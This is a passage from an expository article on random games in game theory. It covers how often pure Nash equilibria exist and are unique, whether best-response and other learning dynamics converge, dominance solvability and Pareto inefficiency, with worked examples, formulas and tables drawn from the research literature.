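In a large table, cells with a shared payoff are far more likely to be equilibria than other cells, so even a small fraction of them can account for most of the equilibria. If one cell in ten has a shared payoff, the mean number of equilibria is 1.4 when each player has ten actions and 5.9 when each has a hundred. Mimun and colleagues prove that if each player has m actions and each cell is shared with probability p, the number of equilibria divided by m approaches p/2 as m grows. The probability of exactly one equilibrium goes to zero for any fixed p above zero, and also when p shrinks more slowly than 1/m. In two-by-two games, that probability falls only from 75% at p = 0 to 67% at p = 1.

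Berg and Weigt instead give the two payoffs in every cell the same correlation, κ, and draw each payoff from a bell curve. The mean number of pure equilibria then scales as m^(2κ/(1 + κ)). The exponent is 2/3 for a correlation of 0.5 and −2 for a correlation of −0.5, so large games have many pure equilibria in the first case and almost never any in the second. The mean approaches a positive constant only when the correlation is zero.

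However, the limit can be a poor guide to games of ordinary size. For a correlation of 0.05, the exponent is about 0.1, and the mean count is still below two when each player has 1,000 actions. The ensemble of Mimun and colleagues has the same correlation when p = 0.05, but its mean count is 26 at that size. The count depends both on how strongly the players' payoffs correlate and on whether they are fully shared at a few outcomes or slightly correlated at all of them.

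With many players, even a very weak positive correlation between payoffs makes a unique pure equilibrium unlikely. Rinott and Scarsini showed that for a fixed correlation, the number of pure equilibria goes to zero if the correlation is negative and grows without limit if it is positive. Pradelski and Tarbush let the correlation shrink as players join. In their model, each player's payoff is a private draw plus λ times the average of everyone's draws. If λ is 1 and there are 100 players, any two players' payoffs have a correlation of only 3%. For any fixed λ above zero, the number of pure equilibria still grows without limit as players are added, and its distribution approaches a bell curve. Such a distribution can't keep a fixed share of its probability on any single value, so the share of games with exactly one pure equilibrium goes to zero.

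Payoffs can also be related across a player's own actions. Amiet and colleagues cite work by Takahashi on two-player games with ordered actions, such as low to high prices, where each player's best response never falls when the other's action rises. This condition greatly increases the expected number of pure equilibria.

### Payoffs on a coarse scale

Ties multiply the equilibria of many-player games, as the win-or-lose example showed. With two players, the outcome depends on how many payoff levels there are per action. Kultti, Salonen and Vartiainen (2010), in *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random two-person games*, assume that the number of levels is r times the number of actions. In large games, the number of pure equilibria then follows a Poisson distribution with mean

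((1/r)/(1 − e^(−1/r)))².

The formula gives the mean number of pure equilibria as the square of a player's average number of best responses to a given action. With ten payoff levels per action, the mean is 1.10, and 36.6% of games have exactly one pure equilibrium, almost the same as without ties. With one level per action, the mean is 2.50, 20.5% of games have exactly one, and 8.2% have none. The paper prints 0.329 as the probability of at least one pure equilibrium in this case, but its formula gives 0.918. With one level for every ten actions, the mean is about 100.

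When payoffs are coarse, with one level per action, games have 2.5 equilibria on average, and an average of one of these gives both players the highest payoff on the scale. A game with several equilibria may therefore still have an obvious one to aim for.

However, many of the extra equilibria are weak, meaning that some player could switch without losing anything. Amiet and colleagues separately count strict equilibria, in which every player would lose by switching. For n players with two actions each, the mean number of strict equilibria is (1 − α)^n, compared with (1 + α)^n for all pure equilibria, where α is again the probability that two payoffs tie. With 15 players and win-or-lose payoffs, only about one game in 33,000 has a strict equilibrium, so the stricter definition doesn't restore uniqueness.

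### Players who affect only their neighbours

So far, each player's payoff has depended on what everyone does. In a large network, it may depend on only a few other players. *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games* (Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel, 2011) studies such games on a graph, where each point is a player and lines connect neighbours. Each player has two actions, and a payoff that depends on the player's own action and those of the neighbours. The payoffs are drawn independently, but a player's payoff stays the same when someone outside the neighbourhood changes action.

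The mean number of pure equilibria is one on every graph, for the same reason as in games without a network. But the share of games with exactly one pure equilibrium can take almost any value, depending on the graph. For example, if no player has neighbours, each takes the better of two actions, and every game has exactly one pure equilibrium.

Suppose instead that 100 players form 50 separate pairs. Each pair plays a random two-by-two game, and the whole game has a pure equilibrium only if no pair is playing matching pennies. The probability of that is (7/8)^50, or 0.13%. The probability of exactly one pure equilibrium is (3/4)^50, or about one in 1.8 million. The mean number of pure equilibria is still one because the rare games that have any have almost 800 on average. Every pair with two equilibria doubles the total.

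Daskalakis and colleagues show that something similar happens in random graphs, where each pair of players is connected with the same probability. The result depends on the average number of neighbours:

- If it is at most about c/n for some constant c, the graph often has no connections at all, and a pure equilibrium exists with at least a fixed positive probability.
- If it is far above 1/n but below about 0.5 ln n, the probability that a pure equilibrium exists goes to zero as players are added.
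- If it is above about 2 ln n, the number of pure equilibria approaches the Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the exactly-one rate returns to 36.8%.

"Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games" shows that adding connections between players in a large random network first makes a pure equilibrium unlikely, then makes one likely again. Pure equilibria are unlikely when the average number of neighbours is below about 0.5 ln n, where n is the number of players, unless there are almost no connections. They become likely again above about 2 ln n. For 1,000 players, these thresholds are about 3.5 and 14 neighbours. The paper leaves open what happens between them.

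The equilibria disappear in the middle range because sparse random graphs contain many isolated pairs, and each such pair has a one-in-eight chance of playing matching pennies. Pairs with other neighbours can also rule out an equilibrium, if they play matching pennies against each other whatever those neighbours do. On a long line, where players have two neighbours each, a given pair away from the ends does this with probability 1/128. A line of 1,000 players contains 500 separate pairs, so the probability of a pure equilibrium is at most (127/128)^500, or about 2%. Such pairs quickly become very rare as players have more neighbours, because the condition has to hold for every combination of the neighbours' actions.

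These results depend on players having only two actions. In *How the Number of Strategies Impacts the Likelihood of Equilibria*, Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues (2014) simulated 5,000 random games for each size of square grid and number of actions. With two actions, the share of games with a pure equilibrium fell as the grid grew, but with four it stayed near the 63% found in games without a network. They proved that on any fixed connected graph, the number of pure equilibria approaches the same Poisson distribution as in games without a network as the number of actions increases. Because the proof keeps the number of players fixed, it doesn't show that four actions are enough on a grid that keeps growing. They also found a small flaw in the proof of one of the earlier theorems on sparse graphs, which Daskalakis and colleagues then repaired.

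### Players who ignore small gains

Players who don't notice or care about small gains may stop switching actions before they reach a pure equilibrium. A pure ε-equilibrium is a profile in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own action, so ordinary pure equilibria are the case ε = 0.

When payoffs are independent, the probability that an ε-equilibrium exists tends to 1 as players are added, however small ε is. Pradelski and Tarbush let the number of actions per player vary up to a fixed limit. Their proof starts from the fact that an action is the best of m with probability 1/m, but is within ε of the best with a slightly higher probability. This small advantage compounds across n players, so the expected number of ε-equilibria grows exponentially with n.

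Suppose each player has two actions and payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1. Two payoffs are within ε of each other with probability α = 2ε − ε². A player who ignores differences below ε treats such payoffs as equal, so the mean number of pure ε-equilibria is (1 + α)^n, the same formula as for ties. With 100 players, the mean is about 7 when ε = 0.01 and about 11,000 when ε = 0.05.

In addition to existence, Pradelski and Tarbush prove that the distribution of the number of ε-equilibria approaches a bell curve if ε is smaller than the range of possible payoffs. (If ε is at least as large as the range, every profile is an ε-equilibrium.) The share of games with exactly one ε-equilibrium therefore goes to zero. A game may still have exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, but players who ignore small gains can stop at many other profiles too.

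The effect of the tolerance, ε, grows with the number of players. In a two-by-two game with uniform payoffs, a tolerance of 0.05 lowers the chance of exactly one pure equilibrium from 75% to 64%. For small tolerances, the mean number of ε-equilibria passes e (about 2.7) at roughly 1/(2ε) players, or about 50 players for a tolerance of 0.01. The exact count remains a reasonable approximation for games with far fewer players than that.

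Tolerating small gains does less to produce an equilibrium when the players' interests conflict. In the model with private draws and a shared average, a negative λ makes payoffs negatively correlated, and Pradelski and Tarbush guarantee an ε-equilibrium in large games only if λ stays above −2ε by a fixed margin. At λ = −1 the payoffs in every profile sum to zero. If the players have enough actions, the probability of a pure ε-equilibrium then goes to zero for any ε below half the range of the private draws and to one for any ε above it, so players would have to ignore very large gains for a pure ε-equilibrium to be likely.

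## When one pure equilibrium fixes the outcome, and when it does not

A game with exactly one pure equilibrium can also contain a best-response cycle, so Wiese and Heinrich sort games into three types. Type A games are convergent with one pure equilibrium, like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Type B games are convergent with several, like the Stag Hunt. In type C games, play cycles from at least one starting point. Matching pennies is type C, and so is any game with a pure equilibrium and a separate cycle.

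### Counting convergent games with two players

Suppose two players have m actions each. We can draw each of the 2m actions as a dot, with an arrow to the other player's best response to that action. Following the arrows shows what happens when the players take turns best-responding. A pure equilibrium is a pair of dots whose arrows point at each other, and a longer loop is a best-response cycle. Each arrow has m possible targets, so there are m^(2m) equally likely patterns of arrows.

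Every dot has an arrow leading out of it, so every path eventually enters a loop. In a type A game, the only loop is one pair of dots pointing at each other. If we replace that pair of arrows with a single line, and every other arrow with its own line, we get a network that connects all 2m dots without any loops, called a spanning tree. Conversely, we can start with any spanning tree whose lines each join an action of one player to an action of the other. If we choose one line to be the equilibrium and point all the other lines towards it, we get the arrow pattern of a type A game.

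There are m^(2m−2) such trees, and each has 2m − 1 lines to choose from. The share of type A games is therefore

(2m − 1) × m^(2m−2) / m^(2m) = (1/m)(2 − 1/m).

When each player has three actions, there are 81 trees with five lines each, which gives 81 × 5 = 405 of the 729 patterns, or 55.6%. Exactly one pure equilibrium occurs in 423 patterns, or 58.0%. The additional 18 patterns combine one pure equilibrium with a cycle. The equilibrium can be in any of the nine cells, and the players' remaining actions, two each, form one of the two versions of matching pennies. No other cycle fits, because a cycle needs at least two actions from each player and can't include the equilibrium's actions.

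The gap widens quickly as games grow:

| Players | Actions each | Exactly one pure equilibrium | One pure equilibrium and convergent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 58.0% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 41.0% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 100 | 37.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 54.5% | 48.4% |
| 4 | 2 | 45.2% | 29.3% |
| 10 | 2 | 37.0% | 1.0% |

Longer loops explain the difference. In a large two-player game, the average number of loops that use j actions of each player is close to 1/j. Loops with j = 1 are pure equilibria, and there is one on average. Longer loops are cycles. Those over two actions of each player add about 1/2 to the average number of loops, those over three add about 1/3, and the sum keeps growing as players get more actions. Large games without a cycle are therefore rare, even though the average number of pure equilibria stays at one.

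Wiese and Heinrich call games with a unique pure equilibrium perfectly predictable, which is correct for two players with two actions each. But when each player has ten actions, fewer than half of the games with a unique pure equilibrium are convergent, and when each has a hundred, about one in nineteen is.

The journal version of Wiese and Heinrich's paper compares the theorem with Stanford's limit of 1/e and notes that Stanford's games may also have mixed equilibria. But the two counts differ because Wiese and Heinrich's excludes games with cycles, whether or not those games have mixed equilibria. For example, the three-action game in the first section has no mixed equilibrium when x is 5, but their count excludes it because it has a cycle.

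#### Players with different numbers of actions

The share of type A games goes to zero only if both players' action sets grow. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (Alon, Rudov and Yariv, 2021) cites a 2019 result by Pei and Takahashi that gives the same two-player figures and also covers unequal action sets. If one player has m actions and the other has k, the share is (m + k − 1)/(mk), which falls towards 1/m as k grows and m stays fixed.

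When one player has two actions and the other has k, the share of random games with exactly one pure equilibrium is (k + 1)/(2k), and best responses always reach that equilibrium. A cycle would need at least two of the first player's actions besides the one used in the equilibrium, and only one is left. When an agent with two options faces one with a thousand, the share is about half.

#### Convergent games with several equilibria

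Wiese and Heinrich also give the share of two-player games that are convergent and have exactly k pure equilibria:

(2m − k) / (m^(2k+2) × (k − 1)!) × (m!/(m − k)!)².

With three actions each, this gives 144 patterns with two pure equilibria and 6 with three, the same numbers as without requiring convergence. With two or more equilibria, each player has at most one other action, which is again too few for a cycle.

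Type A games are more common than type B when each player has at most nine actions. At ten actions, 19.0% of games are type A, 19.7% are type B and 61.3% are type C. When the number of actions per player, m, is large, convergent games make up about 5.4/m of all games, and roughly 63% of them have several pure equilibria. So if we know only that play in a large random game always settles, the game probably has more than one pure equilibrium.

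### Counting with more players

With more than two players, each dot stands for the combination of actions by all the others that a player faces on their turn. A game with n players and m actions each has n × m^(n−1) dots. The arrow from each dot shows the player's best response and leads to the combination that the next player in the order faces. A pure equilibrium is a loop of n arrows, one for each player.

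Wiese and Heinrich fix one equilibrium, merge its n dots into a single root, and count the ways to fill in the other arrows so that every path ends at the root. Each way is a spanning tree, and Kirchhoff's theorem, a standard result about networks, gives the number of trees as the determinant of a matrix. Multiplying by the m^n possible positions of the equilibrium and dividing by the number of patterns gives the share of type A games:

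r^(n−1) − (m − 1)/(m − r) × (1 − (r/m)^(n−1)), where r = 1 + (m − 1)/m^n.

A game with three players and two actions each has 12 arrows. Fixing the position of an equilibrium determines three of them, and the other nine can point in 2^9 = 512 combinations. In 248 of these, every path leads to the equilibrium. Another 31 also have only one pure equilibrium but contain a cycle. The equilibrium can be in any of eight positions, so 8 × 248 = 1,984 of the 4,096 possible patterns, or 48.4%, are type A.

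The share of type A games falls faster with more players than with more actions per player. Ten players with two actions each have only 1,024 action profiles, and 1% of their games are type A. These figures are for a fixed order of moves. Wiese and Heinrich write that other orders would not change the results, but a random order broke the cycle in the three-player example in the first section.

### A convergent game with a better equilibrium elsewhere

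A type A game can have a mixed equilibrium too, as an earlier example showed, and the players may even prefer it. In the following game, the row player chooses A, B or C and the column player chooses a, b or c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 1 | 2.5, 0 | 2.5, 3 |

The row player's best response is A against a, A against b, and B against c. The column player's best response is a against A, b against B, and c against C. Starting from C, the successive best responses are c, B, b, A and a, after which neither player changes action. This path includes every action, so best responses lead to (A, a) from every starting point. Each player gets 1 at (A, a).

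Now suppose the row player chooses B or C with probability ½ each, and the column player chooses b with probability 1/6 and c with probability 5/6. The row player's expected payoffs are:

- A: 3 × 1/6 = 0.5
- B: 3 × 5/6 = 2.5
- C: 2.5 × 1/6 + 2.5 × 5/6 = 2.5

The column player's expected payoff is 1 from a, 3 × ½ = 1.5 from b, and 3 × ½ = 1.5 from c. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so this is a mixed equilibrium. The row player gets 2.5 on average and the column player 1.5, compared with 1 each in the pure equilibrium.

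Small changes to the payoffs shift the mixing probabilities slightly but do not remove this equilibrium, because the unused actions A and a have expected payoffs lower than the others by 2 and 0.5. For example, if the row player's payoff of 2.5 becomes x in both cells, the mixed equilibrium still exists for any x between 1.5 and 3, with the column player choosing c with probability x/3. Games like this one therefore make up a positive share of the independent ensemble.

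If x falls below 1.5, the best responses stay the same but the mixed equilibrium disappears. Tossing a coin between A and B then gives the row player a higher payoff than C, whatever the column player chooses, so the row player never uses C. Without C, action a always gives the column player a higher payoff than c. Without c, action A always gives the row player a higher payoff than B, and (A, a) is the only equilibrium left.

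The original game also has a third equilibrium, consistent with the rule that the number of equilibria is almost always odd. In this equilibrium, the row player chooses each of the three actions with equal probability, the column player chooses a, b and c with probabilities 2/3, 1/18 and 5/18, and the payoffs are 5/6 and 1.

Whether (A, a) is a good prediction for this game depends on how the players choose. Players who respond only to the other's latest action end up at (A, a). But a row player might respond to the long-run frequencies of the other's actions instead. If it has seen b a sixth of the time and c the rest, it expects 0.5 from A and 2.5 from either alternative, so it has no reason to switch to A. Two players who could discuss the game beforehand would both prefer the mixed equilibrium to (A, a).

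The difficulty of computing such equilibria is a weak reason to rule them out. *Nash Equilibria in Random Games* gives an algorithm that searches for equilibria in which each player uses only a few actions. For the two payoff distributions the paper covers, the algorithm finds an equilibrium of a random n×n game with high probability, in time that grows only slightly faster than n³.

### Games that players can solve by elimination

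A stricter condition, dominance solvability, does rule out every other equilibrium. An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the opponents do. Players can cross out their dominated actions, then repeat the step in the smaller game that remains, where further actions may be dominated. If this leaves one action for each player, the game is dominance solvable.

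A strictly dominated action is never a best response, so it can't be part of an equilibrium, pure or mixed. A dominance-solvable game therefore has exactly one equilibrium of any kind, and the game is also convergent. But a convergent game need not be dominance-solvable. The game with actions A, B and C is convergent, yet no single action dominates another.

#### When one player has two actions

Alon and colleagues derive the exact share of dominance-solvable games when the row player has two actions and the column player has k. If the column player's actions are ranked from best to worst against the first row, the action in place j is undominated only if it has a higher payoff against the second row than every action ranked above it. This has probability 1/j, independently for each place.

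Suppose s actions survive. The game is solvable if the row player prefers the same row against all of them, which has probability 2 × (1/2)^s. Averaging over s gives

2 × (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/6) ⋯ (1 − 1/(2k)).

For k = 2 this is 3/4, so in two-by-two games all the conditions so far coincide at 75%: exactly one pure equilibrium, convergence to it, and dominance solvability. They separate as soon as the column player gets a third action:

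| Column player's actions | One pure equilibrium and convergent | Dominance solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 35.2% |
| 100 | 50.5% | 11.3% |

For large k, the dominance-solvable share is about 2/√(πk), so it goes to zero while the convergent share stays above one half. Elimination still simplifies these lopsided games a great deal. If the column player has 100 actions, only about five survive the first round on average.

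#### When both players have many actions

When both players have several actions, each round of elimination affects the likely values of the surviving payoffs, and Alon and colleagues could not find an exact formula. They prove that the share of dominance-solvable games goes to zero as either player's action set grows, and that it falls much faster when both grow. The share of dominance-solvable games also goes to zero among games with exactly one pure equilibrium.

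In simulations of a million games per size, fewer than 5% were dominance solvable once each player had seven actions. At that size, 43% of games have exactly one pure equilibrium, and 27% also converge to it. Eliminating dominated actions hardly simplifies the games it doesn't solve, because nearly every action survives on average when each player has five or more.

The few solvable games also take many rounds of elimination to solve, more than seven on average when each player has ten actions. A player who stops at the third round must choose an action some other way, even though the game has a unique solution.

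In simulations, symmetric, common-interest and constant-sum games were dominance solvable even less often than games with independent payoffs. Games in which a higher action by one player raises the other's best response were solvable somewhat more often, but still less than 2% of the time with eight actions each. Alon and colleagues looked at 86 symmetric three-by-three games that researchers had chosen for six laboratory studies and found that a substantially lower share was solvable than among random games of the same size.

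These figures count an action as dominated only if a single other action beats it. A coin toss between two actions can also dominate a third, as the toss between A and B did to C when x was below 1.5. Counting such cases can make more games solvable, but in simulations with uniform or bell-curve payoffs, the share of solvable games stays nearly as low. In most large random games with those payoffs, players who know only that everyone is rational can't narrow the possibilities to one outcome, even when best responses would always lead to one.

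#### What people do in random games

Alon and colleagues also analysed data from Fudenberg and Liang, who had online participants play 200 random three-by-three games. Row players usually chose their equilibrium action when one or two rounds of elimination were enough to find it. They chose it significantly less often when finding it took three or more rounds, or when the game's only equilibrium was pure but could not be found by elimination.

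That last group directly tests the second premise of the argument about AI agents. These games had only one equilibrium, yet people followed it less often than they did in games they could solve in a step or two. Participants were also about twice as likely to choose a dominated action when only a mixture of other actions dominated it than when a single action did. The data come from people playing small games, so they don't show how a player with more computing power or practice would do.

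Designers can also choose rules that make a game dominance-solvable. Alon and colleagues cite Abreu and Matsushima, who showed that designers can approximately achieve a large class of goals using only such games. Laboratory tests of these designs showed the same limit on how many rounds of elimination people can manage.

### How often pure equilibria are inefficient

One round of elimination solves the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it is as predictable as a game can be by these standards, but its equilibrium is worse for both players than mutual cooperation. A pure equilibrium is Pareto inefficient if some other action profile would give every player more.

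J. E. Cohen worked out in 1998 how often this happens in random games, and Taylor (2010), in *How Often Should One Cooperate?*, restates the formula. Let payoffs be uniform between 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the result because only their order matters. In a two-player equilibrium, the row player's payoff x is the highest of m draws, and so is the column player's payoff y. No other cell in the same row or column can be better for both, since one of the players would have switched to it. That leaves (m − 1)² cells, each of which is better for both players with probability (1 − x)(1 − y). The probability that a pure equilibrium is efficient is the average of

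(1 − (1 − x)(1 − y))^((m−1)²)

over the possible values of x and y. With two actions each, the average of 1 − x is 1/3, so the result is 1 − 1/9 = 8/9. One pure equilibrium in nine is therefore inefficient. The share rises to 20% with three actions, 28% with five, and about 40% in the limit.

Some of these are the worse of two equilibria in a coordination game. In 6.5% of two-by-two games with exactly one pure equilibrium, that equilibrium is inefficient, meaning that another outcome is better for both players. Only one random two-by-two game in 144 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Games with a single, inefficient equilibrium in which only one player has a dominant action are six times as common.

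These shares also change when the players' payoffs are related. In symmetric two-by-two games, the share of inefficient pure equilibria doubles to 22%, and one game in 12 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a zero-sum game, no pure equilibrium is inefficient, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In a common-interest game, only the profile with the highest payoff is efficient, so by Taylor's formula 25% of pure equilibria are inefficient when each player has two actions and 81% when each has ten. Players with identical interests can thus stop at an outcome when both would prefer another, because neither can reach the better one alone.

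Inefficiency in this sense becomes very rare with many players, because an alternative has to be better for all of them. For ten players with two actions each, at most 1.7% of pure equilibria are inefficient. There is still the gap that Quattropani and Scarsini found between the average payoff in equilibrium and the best achievable average, but closing it would almost always leave some players worse off.

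## Learning rules simulated and analysed on random games

In a convergent game, players who best-respond to each other's latest action always settle. People and programs often adapt in other ways, such as remembering earlier rounds, varying their choices at random or trying to anticipate the opponent. Best-response cycles help predict what such players do only if the cycles also interfere with these other ways of learning.

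In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer generated random two-player games and simulated pairs of players who play the same game many times and adapt by the same learning rule.

### Six learning rules

The simulations covered six rules:

- **Reinforcement learning:** a player chooses an action more often if it has paid more than the player has come to expect.
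- **Fictitious play:** a player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past actions as a forecast and best-responds to it.
- **Replicator dynamics:** the probability of an action grows if its payoff is above the player's current average and shrinks if it is below. Biologists use this rule to model evolving populations.
- **Experience-weighted attraction:** a player keeps a score for each action, based on what it earned or would have earned, and favours actions with high scores.
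- **Experience-weighted attraction with noise:** the player updates the scores after seeing a single action by the opponent, instead of the opponent's full mix of probabilities.
- **Level-k learning:** a player predicts how an opponent who uses experience-weighted attraction will adapt next, and responds to that prediction.

Pangallo and colleagues chose learning rules that biologists use or that have support from experiments with people. They left out the more sophisticated rules that computer scientists design to converge.

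They then summarised each game by its cycle share, which is the number of one player's actions that belong to best-response cycles divided by the number that belong to either a cycle or a pure equilibrium. For example, a game with one pure equilibrium and one cycle over two actions of each player has a cycle share of 2/3. Across all games with the same set of cycles and equilibria, the average fraction of starting points from which alternating best responses end in a cycle is exactly the cycle share.

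The main test used 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and independent payoffs, with each game played from 100 random starting points. The cycle share predicted how often learning failed to settle, with an R² of 0.78 for fictitious play and about 0.84 for the other five rules (1 would be a perfect fit). One might expect a looser fit, because these rules all use more memory than best responses do.

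But the errors matter for the argument about AI agents. Some of the 1,000 games had exactly one pure equilibrium and no best-response cycle, which makes them "perfectly predictable" in Wiese and Heinrich's sense. Learning typically failed to settle in these games about 35% of the time, compared with about 20% in games with two pure equilibria and no cycle. Replicator dynamics failed about 60% of the time with a single equilibrium, but Pangallo and colleagues attribute part of this to the limits of computer arithmetic.

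In one of their three-action games, play cycles under replicator dynamics even though there is no best-response cycle. At one point the row player expects a payoff of 0.25. Switching to the third action would raise this to 1.60, while switching to the first would raise it only to 0.29. But the third action's probability has fallen to around 10^(−53), which is too low for it to recover before the first action takes over. Play therefore follows a loop of improvements that are not best responses.

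Learning can also settle in games with no pure equilibrium, by approaching a mixed one. This happened in 32% of runs for fictitious play, 21% for reinforcement learning and under 15% for the other rules. For fictitious play, the test was whether the frequencies of the actions settled, so two players of matching pennies can pass it by showing heads half the time overall while switching between heads and tails forever.

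#### Correlated payoffs

Pangallo and colleagues also varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs. When it is negative, outcomes that are good for one player tend to be bad for the other. With two actions each and no correlation, about 85% of games had no best-response cycle (the exact share is 7/8). With ten actions each and a correlation of −0.7, only 2.7% had none. Part of this drop is due to the larger number of actions, since the share is 39% with ten actions and no correlation, and the rest is due to the negative correlation.

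When the players' payoffs had a correlation of −0.7, most of the learning rules failed to converge about 70% of the time with four actions and almost always with eight. When payoffs were positively correlated, these rules nearly always converged, however many actions there were. With fictitious play, the frequencies of actions often settled even in large, competitive games, where pure equilibria are very rare and the other rules hardly ever converged.

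In a potential game, a single function tracks every player's gains from changing their own action, as in some models of road traffic, so best responses can't cycle. But a game can be close to a potential game and still have many cycles. Pangallo and colleagues blended random games with potential games. When the blend was 80% of the way to a potential game, the average cycle share was 0.05 with three actions per player and 0.35 with fifty.

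These results depend on how the learning rules were set up. The parameters used for experience-weighted attraction allowed play to come close to an equilibrium. With certain other values, play under the same rule always settles, but possibly far from any equilibrium. So the fact that two learners have stopped changing isn't enough alone to show that they have found an equilibrium.

### Two players who best-respond

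For best responses themselves, simulation isn't necessary. Heinrich and colleagues derived the exact probability that two players who start from a random profile and take turns best-responding reach a pure equilibrium. If both have m actions, it is

(1/m) × Σ_{t=1}^{2m} Π_{i=1}^{t} (1 − ⌊i/2⌋/m),

where ⌊i/2⌋ is i/2 rounded down. The table compares this with the share of games that have a pure equilibrium at all and the share that reach one from every starting point:

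| Actions per player | At least one pure equilibrium | Reached from a random start | Reached from every start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 48.2% | 38.7% |
| 100 | 63.6% | 16.9% | 5.2% |

The formula depends on which of two endings the path reaches first. On each turn, a player responds to an action of the opponent that has not come up before, and the response is equally likely to be any of m actions. With probability 1/m, it is the action the player is already using, and play stops at a pure equilibrium. If it is an action the player has abandoned, play has returned to an earlier position and will cycle from then on. Cycling becomes more likely with every turn because the number of abandoned actions grows.

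As in the birthday problem, a repeat comes early. For large m, the path lasts about √(πm) turns on average, which is 18 turns for 100 actions. Each turn has a 1/m chance of ending at an equilibrium, so the path's overall chance of reaching one is about √(πm)/m = √(π/m). For 100 actions, this gives 17.7%, close to the exact 16.9%.

Play is about as likely to end in a cycle of any particular short length as at a pure equilibrium. For example, cycles over four actions of each player are a quarter as common as pure equilibria, but each attracts four times as many starting points on average. Karelas and colleagues show that the longest cycle typically uses a number of actions proportional to √m. Cycles remain few, however. The average number of cycles and pure equilibria combined is about half the natural logarithm of m, so going from ten actions to a thousand adds only a little over two.

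Karelas and colleagues find that zero-sum games typically have as many cycles as games with independent payoffs. Since large zero-sum games almost never have a pure equilibrium, best responses in them almost always cycle. In common-interest games, best responses never cycle and always reach a pure equilibrium.

In large games, even a little common interest can change the outcome. Karelas and colleagues report a result by Mimun and colleagues for games in which the players' payoffs in each cell are identical with a fixed probability above zero. In these games, the probability that best-response play reaches a pure equilibrium approaches one as actions are added. The number of pure equilibria also grows, so an observer can predict that the players will reach one but not which one.

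#### When a smaller improvement works better

Players who always take the best response can be less likely to reach a pure equilibrium than players who take any improvement. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024), in *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games*, cite a result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza for two-player games with independent payoffs. As the number of actions grows, the probability that best responses reach a pure equilibrium goes to 0. If the players switch to any action that improves their payoff, they reach a pure equilibrium, when there is one, with a probability that goes to 1.

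The three-action game from the first section shows why. Its only pure equilibrium is (C, C), and best responses can cycle forever among the four cells where both players choose A or B. At (A, A), the column player gets 2 and could get 6 from B or x from C. If x is 5, C is an improvement but not the best one. If the column player chooses it, the row player has a reason to choose C too, and play can reach (C, C). If x is 1, C is not an improvement, and the players stay in the cycle under either rule. In a large random game, each player usually has so many improvements that some sequence of them leads out of such a cycle.

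### Three or more players and the order of moves

Two players end up at the same place whether they alternate or a random draw picks who moves. If the draw picks the same player twice in a row, nothing changes on the second turn, so the players visit the same profiles but take about twice as long with random draws. With three or more players, the order affects where they end up.

The three-player example by Heinrich and colleagues from the first section shows how. Each player has two actions, and the only pure equilibrium is (1, 2, 1). Suppose they start at (1, 1, 1) and move in the fixed order 1, 2, 3:

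1. Player 1 switches, which leads to (2, 1, 1).
2. Player 2 is already best-responding and stays.
3. Player 3 switches, which leads to (2, 1, 2).
4. Player 1 switches back, which leads to (1, 1, 2).
5. Player 2 is again best-responding and stays.
6. Player 3 switches back, which leads to (1, 1, 1).

Play is now back where it started, and player 1 moves next. At (1, 1, 1), player 2 would switch to action 2 and reach the equilibrium, but player 2 never gets a turn at that profile. Under a random order, players 1 and 2 are equally likely to be the first to move away from (1, 1, 1), so each visit to that profile has an even chance of leading to the equilibrium.

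Wiese and Heinrich remark that random or other playing orders would complicate their graphs without changing the results. This is true for two players. With more players, it is still true for any other fixed rotation, since changing the rotation only relabels the players, but a random order does change the results, even in the smallest three-player games.

To see this, picture the eight profiles again as the corners of a cube with exactly one sink. Each of the sink's three neighbours has an arrow to it. The corner opposite the sink isn't a sink, so it has an arrow to one of its own neighbours. That neighbour isn't a sink either, and its arrow can't lead back to the opposite corner, so it must lead to a neighbour of the sink. The other corners two steps from the sink each have an arrow either to one of the sink's neighbours or to the opposite corner. Every corner therefore has a path to the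 sink, and play in a random order will eventually follow one.

With three players and two actions each, 54.5% of games have exactly one equilibrium, and a random order therefore leads to it in all of them. A fixed order leads to it from every start in only 48.4% of games.

#### How large the difference becomes

The difference grows with the size of the game. Let q be the product of the players' numbers of actions, leaving out the largest. For games with more than two players, Heinrich and colleagues prove that players moving in a fixed order reach a pure equilibrium with probability at least 1/(4√(nq)) and at most 6n√(ln q)/√q, where n is the number of players. Both bounds go to zero as players are added, or as actions are added for at least two players.

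The argument is similar to the one for two players. Each player faces at least q possible combinations of the others' actions, and after roughly √q rounds some player faces a combination for the second time. If the players move in a fixed order, that player responds as before, and play repeats from there. The chance of reaching an equilibrium within t turns is at most t/q, so it is still small when play starts to repeat.

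With two actions per player, the upper bound stays above 100% until there are 19 players, so it is uninformative for games of moderate size. The simulations by Heinrich and colleagues are more useful. They show that a game's chance of reaching a pure equilibrium is close to that of a two-player game with q actions per player, even when q is fairly small. By this rule of thumb, ten players with two actions each (q = 512) would reach a pure equilibrium about 8% of the time.

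When players move in a random order, play can return to a profile without repeating what followed, because a different player may move next. Players get stuck only in a trap, a set of profiles that contains no equilibrium and that no best response leads out of. Amiet and colleagues proved that, with two actions per player, random-order play reaches a pure equilibrium in almost all large games that have one. Heinrich and colleagues found the same in simulations with more actions. With three or more players, the success rate quickly settled near 63%, the share of large games that have a pure equilibrium.

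They also tried orders of play between these extremes, in which three players repeat a fixed list of turns and some players appear more than once. When the randomly generated part of the list was longer, play reached an equilibrium more often but took longer to get there.

Combining random order with the Poisson limit for many players gives a forecast for the independent ensemble:
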